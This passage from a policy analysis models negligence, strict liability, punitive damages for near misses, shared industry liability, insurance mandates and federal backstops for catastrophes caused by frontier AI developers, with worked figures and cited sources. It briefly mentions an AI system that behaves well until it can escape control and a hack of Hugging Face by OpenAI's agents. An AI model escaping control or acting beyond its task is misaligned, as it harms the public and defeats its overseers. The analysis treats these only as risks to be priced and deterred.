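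A less demanding negligence standard can work better. A developer with $130 billion would ignore a standard that required $1.50 billion of care a year, because taking limited care and occasionally going bankrupt would cost it only $0.98 billion. But it would meet a standard of $0.95 billion, and the risk would fall to 0.15%, compared with 0.38% under strict liability. So moving from negligence to strict liability could reduce care among developers that cannot pay for the harm. This result requires courts to know the right standard and apply it without error, which would be difficult in a lawsuit over an AI-assisted pathogen. Even so, an analyst should not assume that strict liability deters more than negligence.

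### What the largest developers could pay

In 2025, several frontier developers plausibly could not have survived a $20 billion judgment. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, chose that figure as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI probably lacked the cash but might have raised it from investors.

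Anthropic has since become far richer. Its S-1, the document a company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public, appeared in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money on hand at $131 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was offering 956 million shares of its own at $83 each, worth about $79 billion before fees. Adding that to the larger cash figure gives roughly $210 billion, enough to pay Trout's $20 billion ten times. This total ignores whatever the company has earned or spent since the filing's accounts ended in June.

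OpenAI is harder to place because the $122 billion it raised in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, does not show how much money it has left. An analyst would need its current accounts or, without them, should test a wide range of exposures. Alphabet, which owns Google, still looks the strongest of the three. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. Alphabet also has a large, profitable business that does not depend on selling AI models.

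A $20 billion test is of little use for analyzing a catastrophe, though. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's $210 billion would cover the hurricane but only 1.3% of the pandemic. The largest developers could now pay for a bad industrial accident, but all of them remain judgment-proof for the worst cases they describe.

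Anthropic has also promised much of its money to suppliers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts and reports that 70% of it, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended filing raised the total to $895.4 billion.

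How far these sums reduce Anthropic's exposure depends on its revenue. If revenue grows as planned, the computing power will be worth what it costs and exposure will hardly change. If growth stalls, the non-cancellable payments could consume all the cash, and exposure would shrink just when Anthropic was under most pressure to cut spending on safety. An analyst should therefore model exposure in good and bad years separately, rather than subtract the payments from the cash and conclude that Anthropic has nothing to lose.

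### Whether cash is the right measure

Anthropic's owners could probably lose more than the company holds in cash. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company's shares were worth $1.5 trillion at the offering price. A firm that owes more than it has in cash can issue new shares, and in some asbestos bankruptcies a trust for the victims took over much of the company's stock. Courts can therefore use the value of a business, as well as its cash, to compensate victims.

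Claimants can reach only the value that survives the accident. Trout points out that an AI startup's assets are mostly software, reputation and staff, and the staff can leave. After a catastrophe, customers might leave too, and the government might shut down the company's best model. For Anthropic, a sensible range for the value claimants could reach is from about $210 billion to well below $1.5 trillion.

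The market value a firm would lose in the accident belongs in the baseline, because its owners would lose it even if nobody sued, and that prospect deters carelessness under every liability rule. Suppose a developer has $200 billion that courts could take. If nothing else motivated it to take care, liability would raise its exposure from zero to $200 billion and save society $6.8 billion a year in the worked case. If the catastrophe would also wipe out $500 billion of its market value, liability would raise its exposure from $500 billion to $700 billion and save only $0.12 billion a year, less than one-fiftieth as much.

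Trout argues that lack of assets is not the industry's main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout thinks the bigger problems are the race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals' ability to copy safety research without paying for it.

The remark about Altman and Musk appeals to intuition, and the worked case suggests that $80 billion should still make a small difference. But the argument about overconfidence is strong, and an analyst can add it to the model. If managers believe a catastrophe is ten times less likely than it is, a developer with full exposure behaves like a well-informed one with $100 billion. It spends $0.35 billion on care and runs a 0.5% risk, ten times the level society would choose. More assets or higher damages would not correct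 that mistake, but a safety rule might, as might an insurer that judged the risk better than the developer.

### What shrinks exposure further

A company's balance sheet can also overstate what its owners stand to lose. Shareholders in a corporation lose at most what they invested. Trout counts Musk's fortune as a reason to think that xAI, his AI company, could pay a large judgment, but courts could not normally use that fortune to pay the judgment unless Musk chose to put more of it into xAI.

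A large company can limit its exposure by moving risky work into a subsidiary with fewer assets. Suppose a parent with $500 billion moves its model development into a subsidiary with $20 billion. If courts respect the separation, the care that liability induces in the worked case falls from $1.15 billion to zero. Courts rarely hold a parent liable for its subsidiary's debts, but a parent whose own staff decided which safety tests to run could be liable for its own carelessness. So an analyst should not assume that the subsidiary always shields the parent, or that an option naming only "the developer" reaches the parent. Shavell suggests extending liability to parents or lenders that can control what the firm does. He also mentions criminal penalties, since prison can deter a manager whose company has no money left to lose.

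Debt reduces exposure because owners lose only what remains after paying the lenders. If a developer with $210 billion borrows $100 billion against its data centres and pays the cash out to shareholders, the owners have $110 billion left at stake and the yearly risk rises from 0.24% to 0.45%. The lenders have little reason to object, because in bankruptcy they take their collateral first, while accident victims normally share what is left with ordinary creditors.

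Suppliers would be among those creditors. If victims claimed $1,000 billion from a developer with $210 billion, suppliers claimed $441 billion for cancelled computing contracts, and every creditor recovered the same fraction of its claim, victims would receive about $146 billion. Suppliers could resell some of the capacity, so their actual claims would probably be smaller. Suppliers' claims reduce what victims recover but don't change the owners' incentive, because the owners lose everything with or without them.

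Expected bailouts weaken the incentive if they protect owners. If the owners of the $210 billion developer see a 50% chance that the government would rescue the company and leave their shares intact, their effective exposure falls to $105 billion and the yearly risk doubles to 0.48%. A government fund that compensated victims after the owners had lost everything would not weaken the incentive. Bessent's refusal to grant developers a liability waiver makes a rescue seem less likely, but the government would find it hard to refuse one after a disaster if the military and much of the economy depended on the company's models.

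A firm would pay no damages for a harm that left no court to enforce them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nobody could sue after human extinction, and probably nobody could after a collapse of government. The developer's managers would die in an extinction, which gives them a powerful reason to avoid it, but they would have that reason under any liability rule.

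Liability may still reduce such risks indirectly. Trout observes that if lesser catastrophes have the same causes as existential ones, preventing the lesser ones should help prevent the existential ones. This is plausible for a model that helps people make pathogens, since the same safeguards would work against a small outbreak and a global one. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control. A developer that cared only about damages would spend its next $100 million on preventing the smaller accident it could be sued for.

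### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes making firms pay in advance for the risk of disasters whose damages could not be collected afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of much worse harm. The Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents might qualify. Compensatory damages would cover Hugging Face's losses, and punitive damages would charge OpenAI for the chance that a similar failure could have been disastrous.

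In the worked case, suppose ten near misses occur for every catastrophe and that care reduces both in the same proportion. A developer that takes no care then has a 10% chance of a near miss each year. If it must pay $100 billion in damages for each near miss, its expected damages are 10 × p(x) × $100 billion, or p(x) × $1,000 billion, which equals the full expected harm of the catastrophe. A developer with $130 billion can pay $100 billion, so it spends the full $1.50 billion on care even though it could not pay for the catastrophe itself.

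The scheme works only if the developer can pay the charge for each near miss. That requires at least H/A near misses for every catastrophe, which here is 1,000/130, or about eight. If there were only five, the developer would have to pay $200 billion for each and would again be judgment-proof. Even with ten, a developer that had paid the $100 billion charge once would have $30 billion left, and its spending on care would fall to $0.90 billion a year until it raised more money.

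Punitive damages for near misses could make a developer more careful, but they could not charge it for the whole risk of extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. For a developer worth $130 billion to face the right incentive, near misses would have to outnumber extinctions by about 26,000 to one.

The Constitution may stop courts from awarding anything close to these amounts. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be lawful. For a near miss that did $50 million of harm, a multiple of nine would allow $450 million, but the worked case requires $100 billion, a multiple of 2,000. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual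 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Extending that reasoning to harm that a future AI system might have done to people outside the lawsuit would be a big step, and in 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuries to such people. State law also usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Congress could avoid some of these problems by creating a civil penalty, though the ban on excessive fines would still apply.

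A jury would also have to estimate how often a near miss of this kind turns into a catastrophe. Experts disagree widely even about the total risk. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of the respondents said 25% or more. A fivefold error in the probability becomes a fivefold error in the damages. Weil's supporters can fairly reply that awarding nothing also assumes a probability, zero, which nobody in the dispute defends. A rough schedule fixed by statute would at least spare each jury from having to make its own estimate.

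The objection that worries me most, if an analyst wants one to test first, is concealment.

A developer that faces $100 billion in damages for an embarrassing incident has a strong reason to hide it. If only half of all near misses were discovered, damages for each discovered one would have to be $200 billion to give the same incentive, which is more than the developer in the example owns. The policy also works against efforts to make companies report incidents, such as the White House task force's recommendation to treat companies that report more leniently. Outside victims would often know that something had happened to them, and employees could report what the company hid. But near misses inside a laboratory, with no outside victim, would produce no lawsuit.

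The precautions that prevent near misses may not be the ones that prevent catastrophes. Weil would have courts award more damages where the same precautions reduce both risks. That is the right principle, but courts would have to decide which precautions do so, a technical question on which AI researchers disagree.

### Making the other developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability for harm that courts could assess but the responsible developer could not pay for. The other frontier developers would together cover whatever remained after the responsible one ran out of money. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the policyholders of a failed rival. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

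Suppose there are five developers with $200 billion each, and one causes the $1,000 billion catastrophe. Each of the five pays $200 billion, so the victims are fully compensated. But the responsible developer still loses only $200 billion, so if it acts alone it spends $0.69 billion on care and runs a 0.25% risk, as before.

Any improvement has to come from the other four developers. Each now expects to lose $2 billion a year from its rivals' accidents (4 × 0.25% × $200 billion), so each has a reason to make its rivals safer. Raising one developer's care to $1.50 billion would cost an extra $0.80 billion a year, but it would save that developer $0.40 billion in expected damages and its four rivals $1.60 billion between them. The rivals could profitably pay for the extra care or insist on it in a joint agreement. Society would gain about $6 billion a year if all five reached such an agreement,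 but it would gain nothing from better deterrence if they could not observe each other's care.

Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer, which many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. He would add an antitrust exemption if necessary. Frontier developers are probably better placed than a regulator to understand each other's risks. But they are also in a race, and a useful inspection might mean showing an unreleased model to a direct competitor. An antitrust exemption for safety agreements could also let them agree to delay products or keep out new firms. Independent auditors could reduce the need to show models to competitors, but somebody would still have to police anticompetitive agreements.

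One objection is that a developer may take less care if its rivals will pay for part of the damage, which is a form of moral hazard. Friedman's main reply is that rivals would pay only once the responsible developer had nothing left, so it would have no less to lose than it does today. The calculation above supports this. He adds that judgment-proof firms already leave the public to bear the losses they cannot pay for, and that rivals are better able than the public to limit this.

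Friedman then weakens this reply by suggesting that the government might want to keep a responsible developer alive, for example if it were close to a safety breakthrough. Owners who expected such an exception would have less to lose, as they would with a bailout. He suggests making the rescued company repay its rivals over time, which would restore some of the incentive. Wiping out the existing shareholders while keeping the laboratory open would restore more of it.

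The formula for dividing the bill is a weaker part of the design. Friedman says safer firms should owe less, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A company could lower its share by building smaller models or selling less, but not by testing its models more thoroughly. A formula that used audit results would reward care directly, provided the auditors were reliable.

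Shared liability also spreads the financial damage: in the example, one accident uses up the assets of all five developers, including four that may have done nothing wrong. The government would then face great pressure to rescue the whole industry, and developers that foresaw this would take the threat of liability less seriously. Capping each rival's payment would avoid this problem but remove most of the incentive, because few companies would open their laboratories to a competitor for a small saving. The industry pool in this comparison limits later payments to $2 billion per developer, so each would expect to pay only $20 million a year for its four rivals' accidents and could save only part of that. Under Friedman's uncapped version, each would expect to pay $2 billion a year.

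Friedman acknowledges that his plan depends on effective liability, since rivals owe nothing unless a court finds the responsible developer liable. If courts did so only 15% of the time, the five developers would treat their combined exposure of $1,000 billion as $150 billion. Even if they monitored each other perfectly, each would spend $0.55 billion a year on care and run a 0.33% risk, more than six times the risk if liability were certain.

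## Estimating how much insurance is available and whether it would reduce risk

Insurance could cover part of what a judgment-proof developer cannot pay, and it might make the developer more careful. To evaluate an insurance mandate, an analyst has to estimate how much coverage insurers would sell and how much premiums would depend on the developer's safety.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often assess a new risk with nine criteria from Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, applies them to generative AI. The right-hand column below applies the same criteria to a frontier developer's liability for a catastrophe.

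| Criterion | What insurers want | A frontier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, at a rate they can estimate | Attackers choose when to strike, and each new model changes the odds |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they could survive | Could exceed the capital of the whole industry |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Billions of dollars per claim |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to learn from | No catastrophic claims yet |
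| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Developers know far more about their models |
| Premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Affordable for the richest developers |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Hundreds of millions of dollars against losses of many billions |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Cover for carelessness is normal, but not for deliberate harm |
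| Legal permissibility | Lawful cover and clear liability | Courts have not settled who pays |

Jia and colleagues found that the most serious problems for insuring generative AI were the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. The Geneva Association acknowledges in its full report that its ratings are subjective, but it still considers generative AI insurable if insurers develop specialised policies and better risk models.

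That verdict concerns businesses that use AI, whose likely claims involve false statements, copyright or failed software. The association expects such losses to become frequent enough in the medium term to study. Catastrophes should stay rare, so insurers would have to price them from simulations and tests of the models. But the association's worry that small businesses could not afford the premiums hardly applies to Anthropic or Google.

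### Why pooling fails when losses come together

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim over an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims. With $130 million on hand, the insurer would run out of money less than once in 500 years.

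Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits every one of them. Expected claims are still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims anything, and in the other year claims total $10 billion. An insurer with $130 million could pay 1.3% of that.

This insurer would need access to $10 billion to pay all the claims it could owe. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, premiums must bring in $500 million on top of the $100 million for expected claims. Customers would pay six times their expected losses, or 6% of the policy limit. When errors are independent, the insurer needs only $30 million of extra capital, which adds $1.5 million a year to premiums. Adding customers makes independent losses more predictable but only increases the total loss from a shared failure.

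Real AI risk lies somewhere between these extremes. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, one model failure could cause thousands of losses among unrelated policyholders, and no insurer has yet priced that risk credibly.

A developer's liability policy has a fixed limit, so the insurer knows the most it could lose on that policy. Insurers can normally afford to offer large limits because they balance them against unrelated risks, such as earthquakes. An AI catastrophe would be harder to balance because it could also bring claims on the insurer's cyber, property and business interruption policies while the insurer's investments fell in value.

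### How much cover a developer could buy

The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to have limits in the low billions of dollars. A few companies hold several such policies, so Trout puts the upper bound for one firm at $20 billion. After talking with insurers, Trout thinks a few specialists might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risk, but probably not much more than $500 million.

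| Amount of cover | What it represents | Share of a $1,000 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $25–50 million | Highest limits on specialist AI policies, according to CSIS | Under 0.01% |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover, according to CSIS | 0.03% |
| $500 million | Point beyond which Trout expects supply to fail | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | Cover required of each developer in this comparison | 0.1% |
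| $2 billion | Rough minimum in Trout's preferred mandate | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | Trout's upper bound for any one company | 2% |

The $500 million figure reflects insurers' uncertainty rather than a shortage of capital. American property and casualty insurers hold a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a $2 billion policy would put less than 0.2% of it at risk. But they don't know how likely a claim is or what other losses would occur at the same time. Better information could therefore increase supply a good deal, although one bad accident could eliminate it.

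The insurers Trout spoke to would charge roughly 6–10% of the policy limit a year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. For $1 billion of cover, each developer would pay $60–100 million a year, if insurers would sell that much. Much of the premium probably pays for capital and for the insurer's uncertainty. If it reflected only expected claims, it would imply a claim for the full policy limit every 10 to 17 years. These figures come from informal conversations, not quotes for a real policy, so an analyst should test prices well outside this range.

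The biggest developers' ordinary legal risks already exceed what the insurance market will cover. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's reported insurance coverage, from its own funds. Anthropic also warns of catastrophic and existential risks in its S-1, which gives underwriters little reason to offer it cheap coverage.

Insurers are removing AI from ordinary business policies. In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. Many older policies don't mention AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so these policies may cover some AI losses that insurers never priced. This unintended cover will shrink as the older policies expire.

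The new exclusions matter most to businesses that use AI. Trout notes that a developer's policies would almost certainly have excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure even before the new exclusions. An analyst can therefore count nearly all the catastrophe coverage from a mandate as new, whereas a mandate for everyday AI errors would partly replace policies that businesses already hold.

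### When a premium changes what a developer does

In the worked case, a developer whose assets, A, are smaller than the harm chooses the level of care, x, that minimises x + p(x)A. Suppose a mandate makes it buy cover of L, and the harm still exceeds A + L. After a catastrophe, the insurer pays L, the victims take everything the developer owns, and the developer loses A, exactly as it would have without insurance. If the insurer cannot observe care, it charges a fixed premium, F, and the developer minimises

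x + F + p(x)A

F does not depend on how careful the developer is, so the best choice of x does not change. The mandate therefore gives victims more money but does not prevent any accidents.

An insurer that can observe care might charge m times the expected claim. The developer then minimises

x + m·p(x)L + p(x)A

and behaves as though its exposure were A + mL. The table shows the results for a developer with $130 billion.

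| Cover and premium | Exposure ($ billion) | Care ($ million a year) | Yearly risk | Gain to society before insurance costs ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 130 | 478 | 0.385% | – |
| $1 billion, fixed premium | 130 | 478 | 0.385% | 0 |
| $1 billion, premium equal to the expected claim | 131 | 482 | 0.382% | 26 |
| $1 billion, premium 16 times the expected claim | 146 | 536 | 0.342% | 363 |
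| $20 billion, premium equal to the expected claim | 150 | 549 | 0.333% | 441 |

The multiple of 16 comes from Trout's prices. With a yearly risk of 0.385%, the expected claim on $1 billion of cover is $3.8 million, and the low end of Trout's price range is $60 million. If the whole premium fell in proportion to the risk, a developer that halved its risk would save $30 million a year. But an insurer has to hold capital against the policy even if the developer is very safe, so much of the price would stay the same, and the $363 million is best read as an upper bound. An analyst needs to find out how much the premium would fall when a developer became safer, which can't be determined from the size of the premium.

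In the worked case, insurance is less likely to change how poorer developers behave, because no developer with exposure below $50 billion spends anything on care. A developer with $20 billion could buy the entire $20 billion of cover that Trout thinks possible, at a premium equal to the expected claim, and still spend nothing on care. Under the alternative risk function, by contrast, every firm takes some care. A developer with only $1 billion that bought $2 billion of cover, again at a premium equal to the expected claim, would cut its yearly risk from 0.95% to 0.88%, which is worth about $770 million a year. But if the premium were 6% of the limit, the cover would cost $120 million a year and might put the developer out of business.

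Insurance can also make smaller accidents more likely. Without insurance, a rich developer that causes $2 billion of harm pays all of it. With $1 billion of cover at a fixed premium, it pays only half, so it has half as much reason to prevent the accident. According to Trout, Gabriel Weil would have the policy pay only after the developer's own assets had run out. Such a policy would preserve the developer's incentive to avoid smaller accidents, and it should cost less because claims would be rarer.

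### How insurers have raised and lowered care

Besides setting premiums, insurers can influence customers by inspecting them, requiring safeguards as a condition of coverage, or paying for safety research. Cyber insurers commonly require multi-factor authentication, and nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect power plants. An AI insurer could require tests for biological misuse before each release and hire people to attack the developer's safeguards.

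Trout cites a study in which Americans who let their car insurer track their driving became 30% safer. These drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so the result may not carry over to developers that buy insurance because the law requires it.

An insurer that covered every developer would also have more reason than any one of them to fund safety research, because it would benefit even when developers copied each other's findings. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and the AI Frontiers commentary *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends this arrangement as a model for AI. It argues that insurers want accurate tests because they pay the claims. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify developers' safety. If developers chose and paid their own verifiers, they might favour lenient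 ones, but insurers could choose the verifiers instead.

The historical record suggests that insurers can reduce risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable. Machinery and working practices also changed in those years, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to insurers.

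An insurer's interests can also conflict with safety. A liability insurer loses money when a court holds its customer liable, so it can gain from hiding evidence as well as from preventing harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes this conflict in cyber insurance. After a breach, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes stop investigators from recording or sharing what they found, in case the findings come up in a lawsuit. Insurers then have poor data on which safeguards failed, even for claims they have paid.

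Schwarcz and Wolff also found that cyber insurers base premiums mostly on a customer's revenue and industry. Insurers assess security with questionnaires that miss technical details, partly because a more intrusive insurer could lose customers to its competitors. As a result, a company's premium often doesn't fall when it improves its security, which is close to the fixed premium in the worked case.

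Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz had already raised broader doubts in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). One, as Trout reports it, is that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer can lose that customer to a rival that charges less because it did not pay for the improvement. They also object to counting deductibles as a way for insurers to reduce risk. A deductible is the part of the loss that the customer has not insured, so at best it preserves an incentive the customer already had. That seems right, and an analyst should not credit a mandate with that incentive. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

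Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, their claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout adds that some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of using an annual questionnaire. Scanning answers part of the criticism, but profitability doesn't, because an insurer can charge its customers the right amount on average without rewarding any of them for being careful. Trout concedes this but argues that premiums based on size would still discourage firms from expanding too fast. That effect would be tiny for the largest developers, because even a premium of $200 million a year, or 10% of a $2 billion limit, is small beside computing contracts worth hundreds of billions.

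A better reason to doubt the comparison with cyber insurance is that an insurer could spend far more on inspecting each AI developer. A cyber policy with a $1 million limit brings in perhaps $500 to $5,000 a year, which won't pay for a serious inspection. A $1 billion policy for a developer would bring in $60–100 million, so the insurer could spend $10 million a year testing its models. The insurer would still have to find people who understood frontier models and persuade the developer to show them unreleased ones.

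Experience with cyber insurance supports a base case in which premiums hardly change with how careful the insured company is. An analyst can add a more optimistic case in which a specialist insurer has real access to the models. That case would need to be labelled as an assumption, because nobody has yet tried this kind of insurer for frontier AI.

### Designing a mandate, and finding someone to sell the cover

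Trout would require a handful of frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The policy would have to cover biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, which insurers would usually exclude. With that much money at stake on a few customers, an insurer would have to study the risk in advance rather than learn from its losses. Trout does not think a mandate would help if it made thousands of AI companies carry $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would then compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

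For the strict liability options in this comparison, the policy would also have to cover crimes by the developer's users. If the insurer could refuse to pay because the developer was reckless, victims would go without compensation in some of the worst cases. A mandate could require the insurer to pay victims first and then recover what it could from the developer.

Trout would bar captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. Google and Microsoft already have them. If a developer pays a $100 million premium to its own subsidiary, the money stays within the group and no independent party does any inspection. Inspection is a stronger reason for the ban than compensation, because for a developer with $210 billion, $1 billion of outside cover adds less than 0.5% to what victims could claim.

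The mandate in this comparison excludes captives, but it lets developers use a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay and then collects from the developer. A letter of credit would probably cost a rich developer far less than insurance. The bank would care whether the developer could repay $1 billion, but would have little reason to study the developer's biological safeguards. So the biggest developers would probably choose the letter of credit, and the mandate would add almost no deterrence. An analyst should separately score a version that accepts only insurance.

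Under an insurance-only mandate, perhaps nobody would sell the cover. Trout acknowledges that a law that stopped AI development for lack of insurance would be a hollow victory. An analyst would have to count the value of the lost AI services as a cost of the rule, and that cost could be larger than everything else in the analysis.

Trout's solution is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026, with Trout and Rune Kvist) describes a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. Developers could lend engineers to it. A mutual returns its surplus to members, so its cover should cost less than an outside insurer's. Federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a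 competitor.

If developers refused to form one, Trout would have the government push insurers into a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to cover alone. Premiums would be higher and insurers would have less friendly relations with developers, but the money would come from outside the AI industry.

These authors all have ties to a company that could profit from a mandate because it helps insurers price and cover AI risk. Dattani co-founded it, Kvist runs it, and Trout works there. Trout says that the research for the 2025 article was finished before the job began and that the company did not fund it. These ties are a reason to look for independent evidence on prices and supply, though they do not make the arguments wrong. The evidence so far comes mostly from Trout's own conversations.

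A mutual would also need capital. To be able to pay one $2 billion claim from its first day, a mutual with five members would need $400 million from each, or reinsurance from the same companies that are reluctant to sell cover now. The largest developers could easily contribute $400 million. Five of them could even contribute $20 billion each to create a $100 billion fund, which would cost $5 billion a year at a 5% cost of capital.

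Like the capped industry pool, the smaller fund would give members little reason to police each other, because each would expect to lose only about $6 million a year from its four rivals' catastrophes (4 × 0.385% × $400 million). Members would have a stronger reason if they expected one company's disaster to bring harsh regulation on all of them, but they would have that reason without a mutual.

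A single insurer for the whole industry could even keep safety standards low. In negligence cases, courts often compare a developer with its peers, so an insurer that covered all of them might prefer common practice to stay lax. Trout recognises this and therefore favours strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm even if every developer was equally careless.

Insurers must be able to pay claims after a catastrophe. Trout would require them to have a strong financial rating, and points out that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence. But that standard allows a 0.5% chance of failure each year, which is higher than a 0.385% yearly risk of catastrophe. An insurer whose only customer was a developer with that risk could meet the standard with no capital behind the policy. A mandate should therefore specify how much money must back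 the cover.

### What a federal backstop would add

Congress has dealt with a similar shortage before. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited or stopped selling terrorism cover. Construction projects stalled because lenders would not finance uninsured buildings. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares very large losses. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insured loss above that amount, up to a national total of $100 billion a year.

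Suppose Congress applied those terms to an insurer that covers five frontier developers for $2 billion each at a 6% premium, collecting $600 million a year. On a $2 billion claim, the insurer would pay a $120 million deductible and 20% of the remaining $1,880 million, for a total of $496 million. The government would pay the other $1,504 million. The insurer's share is almost exactly the amount Trout thinks the market could bear, so a backstop might make a $2 billion mandate workable.

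CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop of this kind for AI and introduce it in stages. Its most urgent recommendation is a national database of AI incidents, because insurers need to know how often losses happen before they can price coverage. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes a similar structure, with mandatory private cover, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the most extreme events. The pool seems misplaced, since recurring losses are the kind private insurers handle best.

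A backstop modelled on the terrorism insurance programme would share only insured losses. In the worked case, it would help pay the first $2 billion and leave the other $998 billion to the developer's assets, the victims and any relief Congress later approved. Like any liability insurance, it would pay nothing to victims who could not prove their case. Because the terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, an AI version would leave the insurer with only a quarter of the claim at stake, and therefore less reason to inspect the developer.

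Catastrophe bonds could supply more private money. Investors put up cash in advance, earn a high rate of interest, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Alphabet has used them for earthquake cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for the extreme AI risks that insurers avoid. Because the cash is already set aside, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent, but the parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as an AI catastrophe. An earthquake's magnitude is much easier to verify than whether a model helped cause an epidemic.

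The government could also charge developers for the losses that no insurer will cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory federal indemnity with a fee that depends on each developer's risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in a survey that rewards honest answers. In the worked case, a developer with $130 billion would pay p(x) × $870 billion a year for the harm it could not cover. At its present level of care, the fee would be about $3.3 billion. Spending the full $1.50 billion on care would reduce the fee to $435 million, so the developer would choose to spend it.

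The fee would give the developer a reason to take care even against a disaster that left nobody to compensate, which no insurance policy can do. Its effect depends entirely on the estimate of risk. If experts always estimated the risk at a tenth of its true level, the developer would face an exposure of $217 billion instead of $1,000 billion and would spend $0.73 billion a year on care, about half the right amount.

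## What the Price-Anderson Act shows about pooled cover and capped liability

The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on liability for nuclear accidents, is the closest American precedent for insuring frontier AI. It combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool, much like the one in this comparison, and caps how much nuclear companies can owe.

### Why Congress limited liability

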